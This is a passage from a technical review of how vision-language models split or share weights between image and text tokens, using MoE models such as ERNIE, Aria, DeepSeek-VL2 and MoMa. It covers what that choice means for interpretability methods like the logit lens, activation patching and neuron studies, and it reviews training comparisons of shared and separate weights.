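The separation is not complete, because Hugging Face's documentation for the model's code, *Ernie 4.5 VL MoE* (2025), also lists shared experts that process both image and text tokens. Its default settings, which approximate a smaller version with 28 billion parameters, use two shared experts and six routed experts per token. In these settings, each image expert has an internal width of 512, compared with 1,536 for each text expert, so the six routed experts for an image token have a combined width of 3,072, a third of the 9,216 for a text token. CogVLM, in contrast, uses the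 same amount of computation for both types of token. A router with a single pool of equal experts could not reproduce ERNIE's lower computation for image tokens, because every route through the pool requires the same amount.

Baidu then dropped the separate groups. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with about a trillion parameters, trained from scratch on text, images, video and audio together. It uses one router and one pool of experts for all four modalities, and activates less than 3% of its parameters for each token. Baidu's team gives two reasons for the change. A shared pool should let knowledge learned in one modality help in others, and it removes the need to decide by hand how many experts each modality gets, which becomes harder with more than two modalities. The MoMa results on expert ratios support the second reason.

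The first reason has less support. ERNIE 5.0 also differs from ERNIE 4.5 in its training data, training objective and ability to generate images and sound, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of routing. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* analyses which experts the finished model uses, but its discussion of routing doesn't compare the model with a version trained with separate groups. The change shows that a large developer no longer considered separate groups necessary, but it doesn't show that they were harmful.

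### Aria and DeepSeek-VL2

The developers of Aria and DeepSeek-VL2 don't describe their models as modality-aware, though other writers sometimes do. In *ARIA*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) call the model's experts "modality-generic" and contrast them with the modality-specific experts of earlier designs. Rhymes AI's Aria has 28 layers, each with 64 routed experts. In each layer, every token goes through six routed experts and two shared experts, which Li and colleagues included to capture common knowledge.

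Li and colleagues wanted experts to specialise because they expected varied multimodal data to require it, so they used many small experts instead of a few large ones. Each expert has an internal width of 1,664, and the eight that process a token have a combined width of 13,312, somewhat more than the 11,008 of Vicuna-7B's single FFN. Li and colleagues did not assign specialities in advance, but they report that some experts came to process mostly image tokens.

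Within Aria's language model, image and text tokens use the same number of experts of the same size. Aria uses 3.9 billion parameters per image token and 3.5 billion per text token, and the difference comes from the vision encoder, which has 438 million parameters.

Aria's first training stage used 6.4 trillion tokens of text and no images, although Li and colleagues describe the model as trained from scratch, which could suggest that it saw images from the start. The second stage used another trillion tokens of text and 400 billion multimodal tokens. Every expert had therefore learned to process text before it received any image tokens. An expert that later handles mostly image tokens began as a text expert, unlike the vision experts in ERNIE 4.5, which Baidu added specifically to process images.

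Aria also balances load more loosely than usual. Li and colleagues found that balancing each expert separately was too restrictive with so many experts, so they balanced the load across groups of eight instead. These groups are unrelated to modality, and one expert can receive many more tokens than the others in its group without a penalty, as long as the group's total stays close to the average.

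DeepSeek-VL2 has the same layout as LLaVA, but its language model comes from DeepSeek's MoE series, DeepSeekMoE. DeepSeek-VL2 has three sizes, with 12, 27 and 30 layers. The two smaller versions have 64 routed experts per layer and the largest has 72, but all three use the same number of experts per token. In their survey, Zheng and colleagues treat modality-specific experts as a separate design from DeepSeek-VL2's.

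Wu and colleagues first froze the language model, including its router, and trained the encoder and connector on 2 billion tokens. During this stage, the router could still send an image token to different experts, but only because the token's vector had changed. In effect, the encoder and connector learned to produce vectors that worked well with the existing router and experts. In the main stage, the researchers trained all parameters on about 800 billion tokens. Roughly 70% of the data combined images and text, and the rest was text only.

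Only the largest DeepSeek-VL2 model has a correction bias, a number for each expert that shifts its score to even out the load. Each expert's bias is the same for image and text tokens, so it does not indicate which type the router is processing. Wu and colleagues updated the biases only during the main training stage. All three sizes use a balancing loss, and its weight in the largest model is a tenth of its weight in the other two.

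Without a type label, the routers in Aria and DeepSeek-VL2 may still have access to the same information. Let $\mu_I$ and $\mu_T$ be the average image and text vectors at some layer. On average, the scores of expert $e$ for the two types differ by

$$w_e \cdot (\mu_I - \mu_T).$$

If the expert's router row points strongly along the difference between the averages, and the vectors of each type do not vary too much in that direction, the expert will process almost only image tokens. A learned router can therefore nearly reproduce MoMa's split in one layer and mix the types in another. But it could learn this split even if a single expert would process both types equally well, because the formula depends only on the vectors' positions, not on what the expert does with them.

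### Three models used in recent studies

Much of the recent evidence about image and text experts comes from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, Kimi-VL-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the routing in all three models, none of which restricts experts by token type.

One MoE version of Qwen3-VL has 48 layers, each with 128 routed experts and no shared ones. Each token uses eight experts per layer. Kimi-VL, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has an initial dense layer followed by 26 layers that each have 64 routed experts and two shared ones. Each token uses six of the routed experts per layer. Kimi-VL's layout is close to that of the middle-sized DeepSeek-VL2, but it uses sigmoid scores with a correction bias, while that model uses softmax scores without one. The bias still affects which experts Kimi-VL chooses after training, so its routing depends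 partly on a balancing mechanism and partly on how well tokens match experts.

Each of Gemma 4's 30 layers has an ordinary dense FFN, which serves as a shared expert, and 128 routed experts, of which each token uses eight. Image and text tokens would therefore share the dense FFN even if the router sent them to entirely different experts. Removing all routed experts still leaves Gemma 4 with an FFN at the affected positions, whereas Qwen3-VL is left with only attention.

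| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer | Used per token | Applied to every token | Router scores | Balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoMa, 1.4B version | 24 | 4 text + 4 image | 1 on average | None | Sigmoid | Expert choice |
| ERNIE 4.5, 424B version | 54 | 64 text + 64 vision | 8 | – | – | Loss |
| Aria | 28 | 64 | 6 | 2 shared experts | – | Loss over groups of 8 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 12 | 64 | 6 | 2 shared experts | Softmax | Loss |
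| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 27 | 64 | 6 | 2 shared experts | Softmax | Loss |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 30 | 72 | 6 | 2 shared experts | Sigmoid | Loss and bias |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | None | Softmax | Loss |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 26, plus 1 dense | 64 | 6 | 2 shared experts | Sigmoid | Bias |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 30 | 128 | 8 | Dense FFN | Softmax | – |

A dash marks a detail that the documentation or study used for that row does not give.

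### One image token and one text token in MoMa and Aria

This example returns to the bedroom photograph and the question "What is on the bed?" It follows two tokens, the image token for a patch of pillow and the text token "bed". The scores and expert numbers below are invented. In both models, the tokens first pass through attention with the same weights, where "bed" can take in information from the pillow patch.

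MoMa then separates the two tokens by type. The image router scores the pillow token 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for the four image experts. Suppose the token ranks in the top quarter of the batch's image tokens for experts 1 and 3. Leaving out normalisation, its FFN output is

$$0.8\,E^I_1(m_{\text{pillow}}) + 0.6\,E^I_3(m_{\text{pillow}}).$$

The text router scores "bed" 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5, and only text expert 2 selects it, which gives $0.7\,E^T_2(m_{\text{bed}})$. The two tokens share no FFN weights, whatever scores the routers assign.

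Aria's single router scores the pillow token and the word "bed" against all 64 routed experts. The pillow token might go to experts 3, 11, 20, 31, 47 and 58, and "bed" to experts 3, 8, 20, 29, 40 and 61. Experts 3 and 20 would then process both tokens, as would the two shared experts, which process every token. Expert 11 would not process "bed" here because six other experts scored higher, but it could process the same word in another sentence.

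If an image token and a text token shared no routed experts, that would be little evidence of specialisation by modality. If two tokens each went to six of 64 experts at random, they would share none 54% of the time. With eight of 128, as in Qwen3-VL, the figure is 59%. Two text tokens can easily share none as well, so evidence of specialisation has to come from many tokens of each type.

Copying a vector from one position to another shows how the designs differ. Suppose a researcher replaces the vector at "bed" with the pillow patch's vector just before the FFN step. In Aria, the router and experts depend only on the vector, so the FFN output is the same at both positions. In MoMa, "bed" still counts as a text position, so the text experts process the copied vector and generally return a different output.

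## What separate weights change in the residual-stream picture

One of the four claims behind shared computation is that a layer applies the same function at every position. Copying the pillow vector to the position of "bed" tests this claim, which holds for the FFN step in Aria but fails in MoMa. The equations also show whether the other three claims hold in each design. These answers are deductions from the architecture, not experimental results.

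| Claim | LLaVA | CogVLM | MoMa | Aria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors have equal width and grow by addition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A layer applies the same function at every position | Yes | No | Attention yes, FFN no | Yes, though tokens may use different experts |
| Shared weights tie directions at image positions to those at text positions | Yes | No | Mostly | Mostly |
| Positions exchange information only through attention | Yes | Yes | Yes, except in training | Yes |

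Models with separate weights for each modality still update the residual stream by addition. In CogVLM, the update is $h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$, and the token's type affects only which weights produce $a_i^l$ and $f_i^l$. In MoMa, Lin and colleagues normalise the experts' output before adding it to the stream, which changes the size of that term, but the update is still a sum. A researcher can therefore split the vector at any image or text position into the contributions of earlier layers.

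Equal width also holds in all four models, but in CogVLM it is more a convenience than a necessity. Text positions receive only keys and values from image positions, and those have the width of an attention head, not of the residual stream. If image and text positions had separate norms, their vectors could differ in width and attention could still pass information between them. This loose coupling is why the third claim fails in CogVLM.

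### Four forms of each attention head

Elhage and colleagues describe an attention head by two matrix products. The query-key product determines which positions the head attends to, and the value-output product determines what it copies from them. With shared weights, each head has one product of each kind. In CogVLM, each head has four of each, because the receiving position and the source position can each be image or text.

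Write $W_{Q,T}$ for the query matrix for text, $W_{K,I}$ for the key matrix for images, and so on. Leaving out norms and position numbers, the score between a receiving position $i$ and a source position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{h_i^\top\, W_{Q,t_i}^\top W_{K,t_j}\, h_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

and the head adds $\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{O,t_i} W_{V,t_j} h_j$ to the stream at $i$.

| Receiving position | Source position | Query-key product | Value-output product | When the image comes first |
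|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | $W_{Q,T}^\top W_{K,T}$ | $W_{O,T} W_{V,T}$ | In use |
| Text | Image | $W_{Q,T}^\top W_{K,I}$ | $W_{O,T} W_{V,I}$ | In use |
| Image | Image | $W_{Q,I}^\top W_{K,I}$ | $W_{O,I} W_{V,I}$ | In use |
| Image | Text | $W_{Q,I}^\top W_{K,T}$ | $W_{O,I} W_{V,T}$ | Unused, except for text before the image |

The receiving position determines the output matrix because the head sums the values from all sources before multiplying by $W_O$. For example, llama.cpp runs image and text tokens in separate batches and picks one set of weights for each batch. When the question's batch runs, the image's keys and values are already in memory, and the text output matrix multiplies a sum that includes the image's values.

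When the image comes first, the causal mask rules out the last row of the table, since no patch can attend to a later question. The row then applies only to a start-of-sequence token or an instruction placed before the image. All the weights are still used, because image queries are also compared with the keys of other patches, and text keys with the queries of other text tokens. If a conversation contains a second image, its patches can attend to the earlier text, so all four forms are in use. The same is true when a model generates an image from a caption.

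As long as the text weights are frozen, the text-text products are identical to Vicuna's. A description of what a head does in Vicuna would therefore apply to the text-text form but would need checking for the others. Even the text-text form can behave differently when there is an image, because one softmax covers all source positions. With 1,225 patches included, a word may attend less to the words before it, although the same matrices still produce the score between two given vectors.

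LLaVA, MoMa and Aria need none of this bookkeeping, since their attention weights do not depend on type.

### Rotating the image vectors

Elhage and colleagues point out that the coordinates of the residual stream have no special significance. Rotating the whole stream leaves the model's behaviour unchanged if all the matrices that read from it or write to it are rotated to match. *ARO* (2026) states that for this to hold in an ordinary transformer, the embeddings, every layer and the output layer must all use the same rotation. Image and text vectors then rotate together, so the angle between them stays the same.

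CogVLM also lets us rotate the residual stream at image positions alone. For any rotation matrix $R$ (so $R^\top R = I$), we multiply every vector that enters at an image position by $R$. We replace every image-specific matrix $W$ that reads from the stream (queries, keys, values and the FFN's input) with $WR^\top$, and every one that writes to it (the attention output and the FFN's output) with $RW$.

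Each reading matrix then returns what it returned before,

$$(WR^\top)(Rh_i) = Wh_i,$$

so the queries, keys, values and activations inside the FFN do not change. Each writing matrix adds a rotated version of its old output, and the stream stays rotated from layer to layer:

$$Rh_i + Ra_i + Rf_i = R(h_i + a_i + f_i).$$

Image positions affect text positions only through their keys and values. These are the same as before, so every text vector and every answer is also the same. The output layer would give different results at image positions, but CogVLM never uses it there.

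The argument still holds with normalization layers. CogVLM uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. A rotation leaves the size unchanged, as *QuaRot* (2024) notes in its sketch of the same result for whole models. Image and text tokens share the gains, so the image-specific reading matrix becomes $WGR^\top G^{-1}$ instead of $WR^\top$, where $G$ is the diagonal matrix of gains. This works as long as no gain is zero. LayerNorm also subtracts the average coordinate, so models that use it must first be rewritten as *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes.

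A two-dimensional example shows how the rotation affects interpretation. Suppose the output layer's row for "plate" is $(1, 0)$, its row for "Tuesday" is $(0, 1)$, and an image patch showing part of a plate has the vector $(3, 1)$. The logit lens scores "plate" 3 and "Tuesday" 1. If the image value matrix has the single row $(1, 2)$, the patch passes on the value $3 + 2 = 5$. Rotating by 90 degrees changes the patch's vector to $(-1, 3)$ and the value row to $(-2, 1)$, which still gives $2 + 3 = 5$. The model's answers stay the same, but the logit lens now scores "plate" −1 and "Tuesday" 3.

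A rotation in Vicuna's 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters, and all of these rotated models compute the same function. CogVLM's behaviour therefore cannot show that a direction means the same thing at image and text positions. The design allows the meanings to differ, though the trained model may well have aligned them.

The argument also depends on the visual expert having its own attention output matrix, which is in the released code but not in the description by Wang and colleagues. A shared output matrix would add unrotated vectors to a rotated stream, and the sum would no longer be a rotation of the original stream.

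### What ties the directions together

MoMa has separate FFN experts for images but shared attention, and this removes most of the freedom. Suppose someone rotates its image vectors and compensates in the image experts. The query matrix has to keep giving the same queries for text, and if text vectors spread over every direction of the stream, it cannot change at all. At image positions it must then satisfy

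$$W_Q R h_i = W_Q h_i.$$

If $W_Q$, taken over all heads, is invertible, this implies $Rh_i = h_i$, so the rotation leaves every image vector unchanged. Any remaining freedom to rotate image vectors is limited to directions that have no effect on attention in any layer, or that text hardly uses.

MoMa's output layer also ties its image positions to its text positions. The model predicts image tokens and words from a single vocabulary, so the same matrix reads the stream at both kinds of position. A separate output layer for image positions would not create this tie, because it could rotate along with everything else. *Representation Forcing for Bottleneck-Free Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes a model with three groups of FFN experts that is trained to predict both discrete codes and pixels at image positions. Its image positions are tied to its text positions mainly by the self-attention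 that all tokens share.

Aria shares attention too, and its router adds a constraint. A rotation would have to preserve every score $w_e \cdot m_i$ to keep the routing unchanged. The router alone would constrain the rotation only weakly, because it has 1,792 rows (64 experts in each of 28 layers) and each row fixes at most one direction. An expert adds a constraint only if both image and text tokens use it. An expert that processed only image tokens could absorb a rotation, as CogVLM's visual expert can, but Aria's two shared experts per layer cannot because they process every token.

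Shared weights apply the same operation to a given direction at image and text positions, but they don't determine what that direction represents. An attention head could read "plate" from one direction at image positions and a different direction at text positions, then map both to the same value. Shared attention therefore rules out an arbitrary rotation between image and text representations, but still allows the two to encode the same content differently.

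CogVLM's architecture doesn't force a direction to have the same effect at image and text positions, but the copied starting weights probably help, because they gave each direction the same effect at both when training began. The loss is the same for every rotation of the image vectors, so its gradient has no component that would only rotate them. A visual expert with random starting weights would not begin with this match. Comparing the two versions with the logit lens would show how much the copied weights matter.

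*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates take on special significance in trained transformers, contrary to the theory. It provisionally attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each parameter's update separately and so does not treat all rotations alike. This effect might pull image and text vectors towards the same coordinate axes, but that would not make an axis mean the same thing for both.

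### Which methods still work

The logit lens works at CogVLM's text positions as it does in any language model. At image positions it depends on an alignment between image and text directions that nothing in the design enforces. If the lens returns sensible words there, that is good evidence of alignment, because a random rotation would scramble them. If it returns nonsense, the vectors may lack the content or may hold it in other directions. Alignment is easier to test with a graded measure. *Encoded but Unused* computes the rank of a chosen word among all vocabulary items, and under a random rotation the right word would rank near the middle on average.

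Krojer and colleagues prefer comparing image vectors with text vectors to using the logit lens, but their method has the same weakness in CogVLM, because a rotation changes the similarity between image and text vectors. ExpertLens, which Marsili and colleagues use to decode a router's rows into words through the output layer, has this weakness too. They apply it to models with shared attention and a shared router, where the assumption is more reasonable. MoMa's output layer also covers image codes, so a logit lens at image positions should mostly return codes, and a researcher who wants words would have to restrict the results to words.

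One way to read CogVLM's image vectors is immune to rotation. Instead of applying the output layer directly, a researcher can send the vector through a head first:

$$W_U\, W_{O,T}\, W_{V,I}\, h_j.$$

This gives the words that the head would promote at a text position if it attended to patch $j$. The image value matrix applies whatever translation the model has learned. However, each head needs a separate reading, and later layers may still change what it writes.

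Activation patching replaces a vector in one run of the model with a vector from another run and measures the effect on the answer. Swapping one image vector for another is valid in all these designs. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) moved image vectors from late layers back to earlier layers at the same positions, which raised accuracy on visual tasks by 4.6 percentage points on average. The paper tested models with shared weights, but the procedure would make sense in CogVLM too, since a rotation has to be the same in every layer. But if an image vector were moved to a text position, Vicuna's weights would read a vector that only the visual expert had processed, and the test could fail because of that mismatch alone.

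Ablations also need a baseline of the right type. When Neo and colleagues overwrote image tokens in LLaVA, they used an average vector from the image tokens of 50,000 pictures, partly to keep its length typical of an image token. Ge and colleagues apply the same principle to whole sets of weights by removing experts only at image positions or only at text positions. In a routed model, a patched vector may also go to different experts. The researcher has to choose between letting the route change and holding it fixed, and the two choices measure different effects. Gradient-based estimates of a patch's effect miss these switches because a gradient describes small changes, while the choice of experts can change abruptly.

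A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the stream to change the model's behaviour. Suppose they derive a vector $v$ from text and add it at an image position in the rotated model. The image matrices read it as

$$WR^\top(Rh_i + v) = Wh_i + WR^\top v,$$

where the intended effect was $Wv$. The remedy is to derive the vector from differences between images, which rotate along with everything else. In Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, whose attention and router are shared, text-derived vectors do work on images: Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Thinking*, used them to change which digit the model acted on. That result cannot be carried over to CogVLM.

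Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn to rebuild a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. *Through the LENS* (2026) surveys their use in vision encoders and in the language models behind vision-language systems. An autoencoder trained on CogVLM's text positions might not be valid at its image positions. Training it on both would not solve this, because the same direction could stand for a word at text positions and for something unrelated at image positions. Researchers would have to label each direction separately for each token type. In Aria, an autoencoder for the residual stream can cover both types, but one that models what an FFN does would need to account for the experts.

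Separate weights change neuron studies the most. A neuron here is one of the values in the hidden layer of an FFN. LLaVA 1.5 7B has 352,256 neurons, and each one processes both image and text tokens, though it may respond strongly to only one type. CogVLM, whose language model is the same size, has 352,256 neurons for text and another 352,256 for images. No FFN neuron in CogVLM can respond to both doughnuts in a photograph and the word "doughnuts", because none receives both image and text tokens. Neuron 500 in a text FFN and neuron 500 in the image FFN in the same layer started from the same Vicuna neuron, but researchers have to test whether the two are still similar. Aria has almost 3 million neurons in its routed experts, and each one is active only for the tokens that the router sends to its expert, so a neuron's average response depends on the router's choices as well as on what the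 neuron responds to.

Even with shared weights, comparisons of a neuron's importance across modalities need to account for the number of tokens. *MINER* (2024), a method for finding modality-specific neurons in models such as Qwen2-VL, computes each neuron's importance separately for each modality and divides by the number of tokens. Without that correction, a 576-token image would outweigh a six-token question.

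Direct attribution splits an output word's score into contributions from individual layers and heads. It relies only on addition and on applying the output layer at the final position, which is a text position when the model answers a question. The contributions therefore sum exactly to the score in every design, once the final norm's scale is held fixed. An MoE layer's contribution splits further into one term per expert. Tracing a contribution back to the image requires the text-image product from the head table. Using Vicuna's own value matrix there would give a wrong number without any visible error.

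Some measurements need only a separate average for each token type. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) compares the length of the vector attention adds to the residual stream with the length of the vector the FFN adds, separately for image and text tokens. Rotation does not change lengths, so the comparison would be as valid in CogVLM as in LLaVA. However, how much a component adds may differ from how much the answer depends on it.

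### Did shared weights ever guarantee shared computation?

A sceptic could reply that dense models already treat images and text differently. If different neurons respond to each, CogVLM only makes an existing division explicit, and methods that assumed a shared computation were already poorly justified for dense models.

A dense FFN can certainly divide itself in this way. Suppose some linear function $s(h)$ of the stream equals 1 for image tokens and 0 for text tokens. A neuron that computes

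$$\max\big(0,\; w \cdot h - C(1 - s(h))\big)$$

with a large constant $C$ behaves normally for image tokens and is always zero for text. Neurons with the opposite setting serve only text. A dense FFN of twice the width could reproduce CogVLM's pair of FFNs exactly, if both used this simple kind of neuron. It would need twice the computation per token, since it would calculate all the zeros as well.

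Real dense models partly divide their neurons by modality. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) sorted the neurons of LLaVA 1.5 by their responses to 23,000 image-text pairs. For each neuron, they took the 50 samples with the strongest responses and checked whether image tokens, text tokens or both were highly active. At a cut-off of 80% of these samples, 5.4% of neurons were visual, 14.2% were text neurons and 5.5% were multimodal. A further 5.7% responded strongly to neither, and the remaining 69% or so had no clear type. The multimodal neurons usually responded to the same concept, such as neckties, in both images and text.

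These percentages depend on thresholds that differ between the two token types, and a strong response does not establish that the neuron is necessary for the model's performance. Neurons classed as unresponsive also contribute to accuracy. When Xu, Lan and colleagues removed the 14.6% of neurons most likely to be unresponsive, accuracy on questions about images fell from 65.6% to 58.9%. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered it further, to 54.3%.

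Nikankin and colleagues come closer to addressing the objection because they looked for the components that matter to an answer. They gave three dense models the same five tasks in two forms, such as counting objects in a picture and counting words in a list. For each form, they searched for a small set of attention heads and neurons that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. On average, the image and text sets shared only 18% of their components. The overlap was close to zero at the positions holding the picture or the list, even in Gemma 3, whose language model saw images throughout its pretraining.

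The overlap was also low at the question positions (12%), although the question was text in both cases. Using different components therefore does not necessarily mean that a model treats image and text tokens differently. It can also reflect redundancy, since the models still performed well when Nikankin and colleagues swapped the two sets of components at the question positions. Swapping them at the picture and list positions reduced performance to the level of random components. This is stronger evidence for the objection than the overlap figures, because swapping tests what the components do.

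Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, reached a different-sounding conclusion about frozen language models with a trained connector. Image and text vectors occupied clearly separate regions of the stream but relied on largely the same weights. For each dataset, they selected the weights with the highest scores, based on each weight's size and the strength of its input. They measured the overlap between two selections as intersection over union, the number of weights in both divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.69 between two sets of questions about images, and 0.65 between one of those sets and a set of captions without images.

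Shukor and Cord kept either 50% or 70% of the weights, so two random selections of those sizes would already score 0.33 or 0.54. Large weights also tend to be selected whatever the input, which raises the overlap further. The small drop in the score when text replaced images in the comparison is therefore more informative than the score itself. A selection made for one modality also worked for others with only a slight loss.

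The two studies are compatible. Shukor and Cord looked for the half or more of the weights that a model could manage with, while Nikankin and colleagues isolated the 7% to 15% of components that matter most for a narrow task. Images and text can share a large set of weights and still differ in the components that matter most for a particular task.

So the objection is right that applying the same weights to image and text doesn't mean using them in the same way. But this doesn't affect the rotation argument, which concerns what a vector would do if it appeared at another position. In a dense model, a vector copied from an image position to a text position passes through exactly the same FFN, however rarely text reaches that region of the stream. This also holds in Aria, but not in CogVLM. A clean split between Aria's image and text experts might be a more visible version of the partial division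 that dense models already have.

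## Training comparisons of shared and separate weights

If dense models already use partly different neurons for images and text, giving each its own weights might make the model larger without improving it much. Testing this requires training models that differ only in whether images and text share weights, but the models compared usually differ in other ways too. Those with separate weights tend to have more parameters or keep their pretrained weights frozen, and either difference can raise scores even if images and text don't need different processing.

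### CogVLM's ablations

Wang and colleagues trained several variants of CogVLM for 6,000 steps with 8,192 image-text pairs per step, a twentieth of the first stage of its full pretraining. The COCO and NoCaps benchmarks measure how closely the model's captions match human ones. The other three measure accuracy on questions about images. OKVQA's questions need outside knowledge, and TextVQA's are about text in the picture.

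| Trained along with the connector | Trainable parameters | COCO | NoCaps | OKVQA | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.14 billion | 131.2 | 111.5 | 55.1 | 40.7 | 73.8 |
| Language model, no visual expert | 6.9 billion | 140.3 | 118.5 | 56.8 | 44.7 | 78.9 |
| Visual expert in every fourth layer | 1.7 billion | 138.7 | 117.4 | 58.9 | 44.1 | 77.6 |
| Visual expert, FFN only | 4.4 billion | 140.0 | 118.7 | 58.2 | 45.1 | 78.6 |
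| Visual expert, random start | 6.6 billion | 138.0 | 117.9 | 55.9 | 44.0 | 79.1 |
| Full visual expert | 6.6 billion | 142.8 | 120.1 | 59.3 | 45.3 | 80.0 |

The full visual expert beats the tuned language model on all five benchmarks, by 2.5 points on COCO and OKVQA and by 0.6 on TextVQA. The two variants train a similar number of parameters, but the one with the visual expert has about twice as many in total because it also keeps Vicuna's weights.

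Separate image weights alone did not produce the advantage. The randomly initialized visual expert also has them, yet it scores below the tuned language model on everything except VQAv2. Removing the attention half of the visual expert lowers scores by 0.2 to 2.8 points and leaves the model roughly level with the tuned language model on captions.

On OKVQA, even a visual expert in every fourth layer, with a quarter of the trainable parameters, beats the tuned language model by 2.1 points, although it loses on the other four benchmarks. The tuned model may have forgotten facts that OKVQA questions require. The language model's MMLU score fell to 24.9 in only 2,500 steps, and the ablation runs lasted more than twice as long. But frozen text weights alone don't ensure a good OKVQA score, since the randomly initialized variant also has them and scores only 55.9.

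Some of these differences may also be noise. The table has one score per variant, and OKVQA scores are sensitive to details unrelated to separation. Wang and colleagues normally average the model's weights during training. Without that averaging, the full visual expert's OKVQA score drops from 59.3 to 57.1, almost as low as the tuned language model's.

A fairer comparison for the visual expert is with a language model trained on images and ordinary text together, and GLM-4V-9B is roughly such a model. CogVLM2 and GLM-4V-9B also have different base language models (LLaMA3-8B and GLM-4-9B), different maximum resolutions and somewhat different question-answering data, although Hong and colleagues describe the visual expert as the only difference between their training recipes. CogVLM2 scores higher on five of eleven image benchmarks, including DocVQA (92.3 to 81.0) and ChartQA (81.0 to 71.1),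 and GLM-4V-9B scores higher on the other six, including MMStar (58.7 to 50.5) and AI2D (81.1 to 73.4). Gaps this large in both directions look more like effects of data and base models than of one architectural choice. Hong and colleagues also updated all parameters of both models during fine-tuning, so CogVLM2's text weights did not stay frozen.

### MoMa at equal compute

In a cleaner test, Lin and colleagues compared a MoMa model that has four experts for text tokens and four for image tokens with a model whose eight experts accept any token. Both models have 7.1 billion parameters, use as much computation per token as a dense model with 1.4 billion, and train on the same trillion tokens.

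Lin and colleagues express the result as a saving in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations. A saving of 3 means a model reaches the dense model's final training loss with a third of the FLOPs. They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on held-out data. Lower perplexity is better.

| Measure | Dense | 1 text + 1 image expert | 8 mixed experts | 4 text + 4 image experts |
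|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs saving, overall | 1 | – | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| FLOPs saving, text | 1 | – | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| FLOPs saving, images | 1 | – | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Perplexity of COCO captions, given the image | 21.7 | 21.9 | 18.9 | 20.9 |
| Perplexity of VQAv2 answers | 20.0 | 19.8 | 18.9 | 19.8 |
| Perplexity of COCO images, given the caption | 458.3 | 416.7 | 426.5 | 392.5 |
| Commonsense questions, text only (% correct) | 52.4 | 53.3 | 54.8 | 54.2 |

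The headline saving of 3.7 comes from predicting image tokens. On text, the mixed experts save more, and they are better at captions, at answers about images and at commonsense questions. Those are the tasks of a model that reads images and writes text. For such a model, these figures favour letting image and text tokens use the same experts. (The mixed experts don't win on all text. On captions from Shutterstock, a stock-photo site, the separate experts' perplexity is 10.5 and the mixed experts' is 33.7.)

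Text probably does worse with separate experts because it can use only four of them instead of eight. In a smaller model, Lin and colleagues found that text loss kept improving each time they doubled the number of experts, while image loss improved little beyond two experts per modality. Consistent with this, a model with one text expert and one image expert nearly matched the image loss of a model with eight mixed experts but had a much higher text loss.

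The image result is harder to interpret. With expert-choice routing in a mixed pool, text tokens could take part of the image tokens' share of computation. MoMa's groups guarantee each image token one image expert on average. Some of the image gain may come from this guarantee rather than from experts better suited to images.

Lin and colleagues computed the savings from training loss, which was measured while the experts could still use later tokens to decide which tokens to process. The perplexities and commonsense scores avoid this problem because they come from the auxiliary routers. The savings in FLOPs also don't translate fully into savings in time. At the 435-million-parameter scale, separate experts slowed training by 17% compared with the dense model, and mixed experts by 9%. If the same slowdowns apply to the larger models, the overall savings in time are about 3.1-fold for separate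 experts and 2.7-fold for mixed experts.

### Learned routing in models trained from scratch

In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) compared fixed and learned assignment of tokens to weights in models that output only text. They trained the models from scratch on image captions, web documents with images, and plain text, and replaced the vision encoder with a single linear layer that turns image patches into vectors. One version had one FFN for images and another for text. The other had eight experts and a router that chose one for each token. At several model sizes and training lengths, the routed version had a clearly lower loss on captions and on documents with images.

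Each token passes through one FFN in either version, so computation is about equal, but the routed version has four times as many FFN parameters. MoMa has several experts per modality, but Shukor and colleagues' fixed version does not. Their comparison therefore resembles MoMa's comparison of eight mixed experts with one text and one image expert, in which the mixed experts also did better on text. The two studies agree on this point, although Shukor and colleagues conclude that modality-agnostic routing is better and Lin and colleagues recommend separate groups.

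Size alone seems to explain part of the benefit of routing. Shukor and colleagues found that their routed models had a large advantage over dense ones at small sizes, but the advantage shrank as the dense models grew. They tried only one routed configuration and warn that others might behave differently.

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch to write text and to generate images from noise. Giving images and text separate FFNs lowered text perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13 and raised an image-generation score from 0.45 to 0.47. In a longer comparison on about a trillion tokens, separate FFNs also improved answers to questions about images. In MoMa, by contrast, the benefit was largely limited to producing images.

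Separate FFNs raised the parameter count from 1.5 to 2.3 billion without adding computation per token. A shared FFN uses the same weights for text and images, while a text FFN of equal size uses all its weights for text. The gain could therefore come from the added capacity rather than from dividing tokens by modality. To test this, researchers could train a model with two FFNs of the same size but assign tokens to them by a rule unrelated to modality, such as whether a token's position in the sequence is odd or even.

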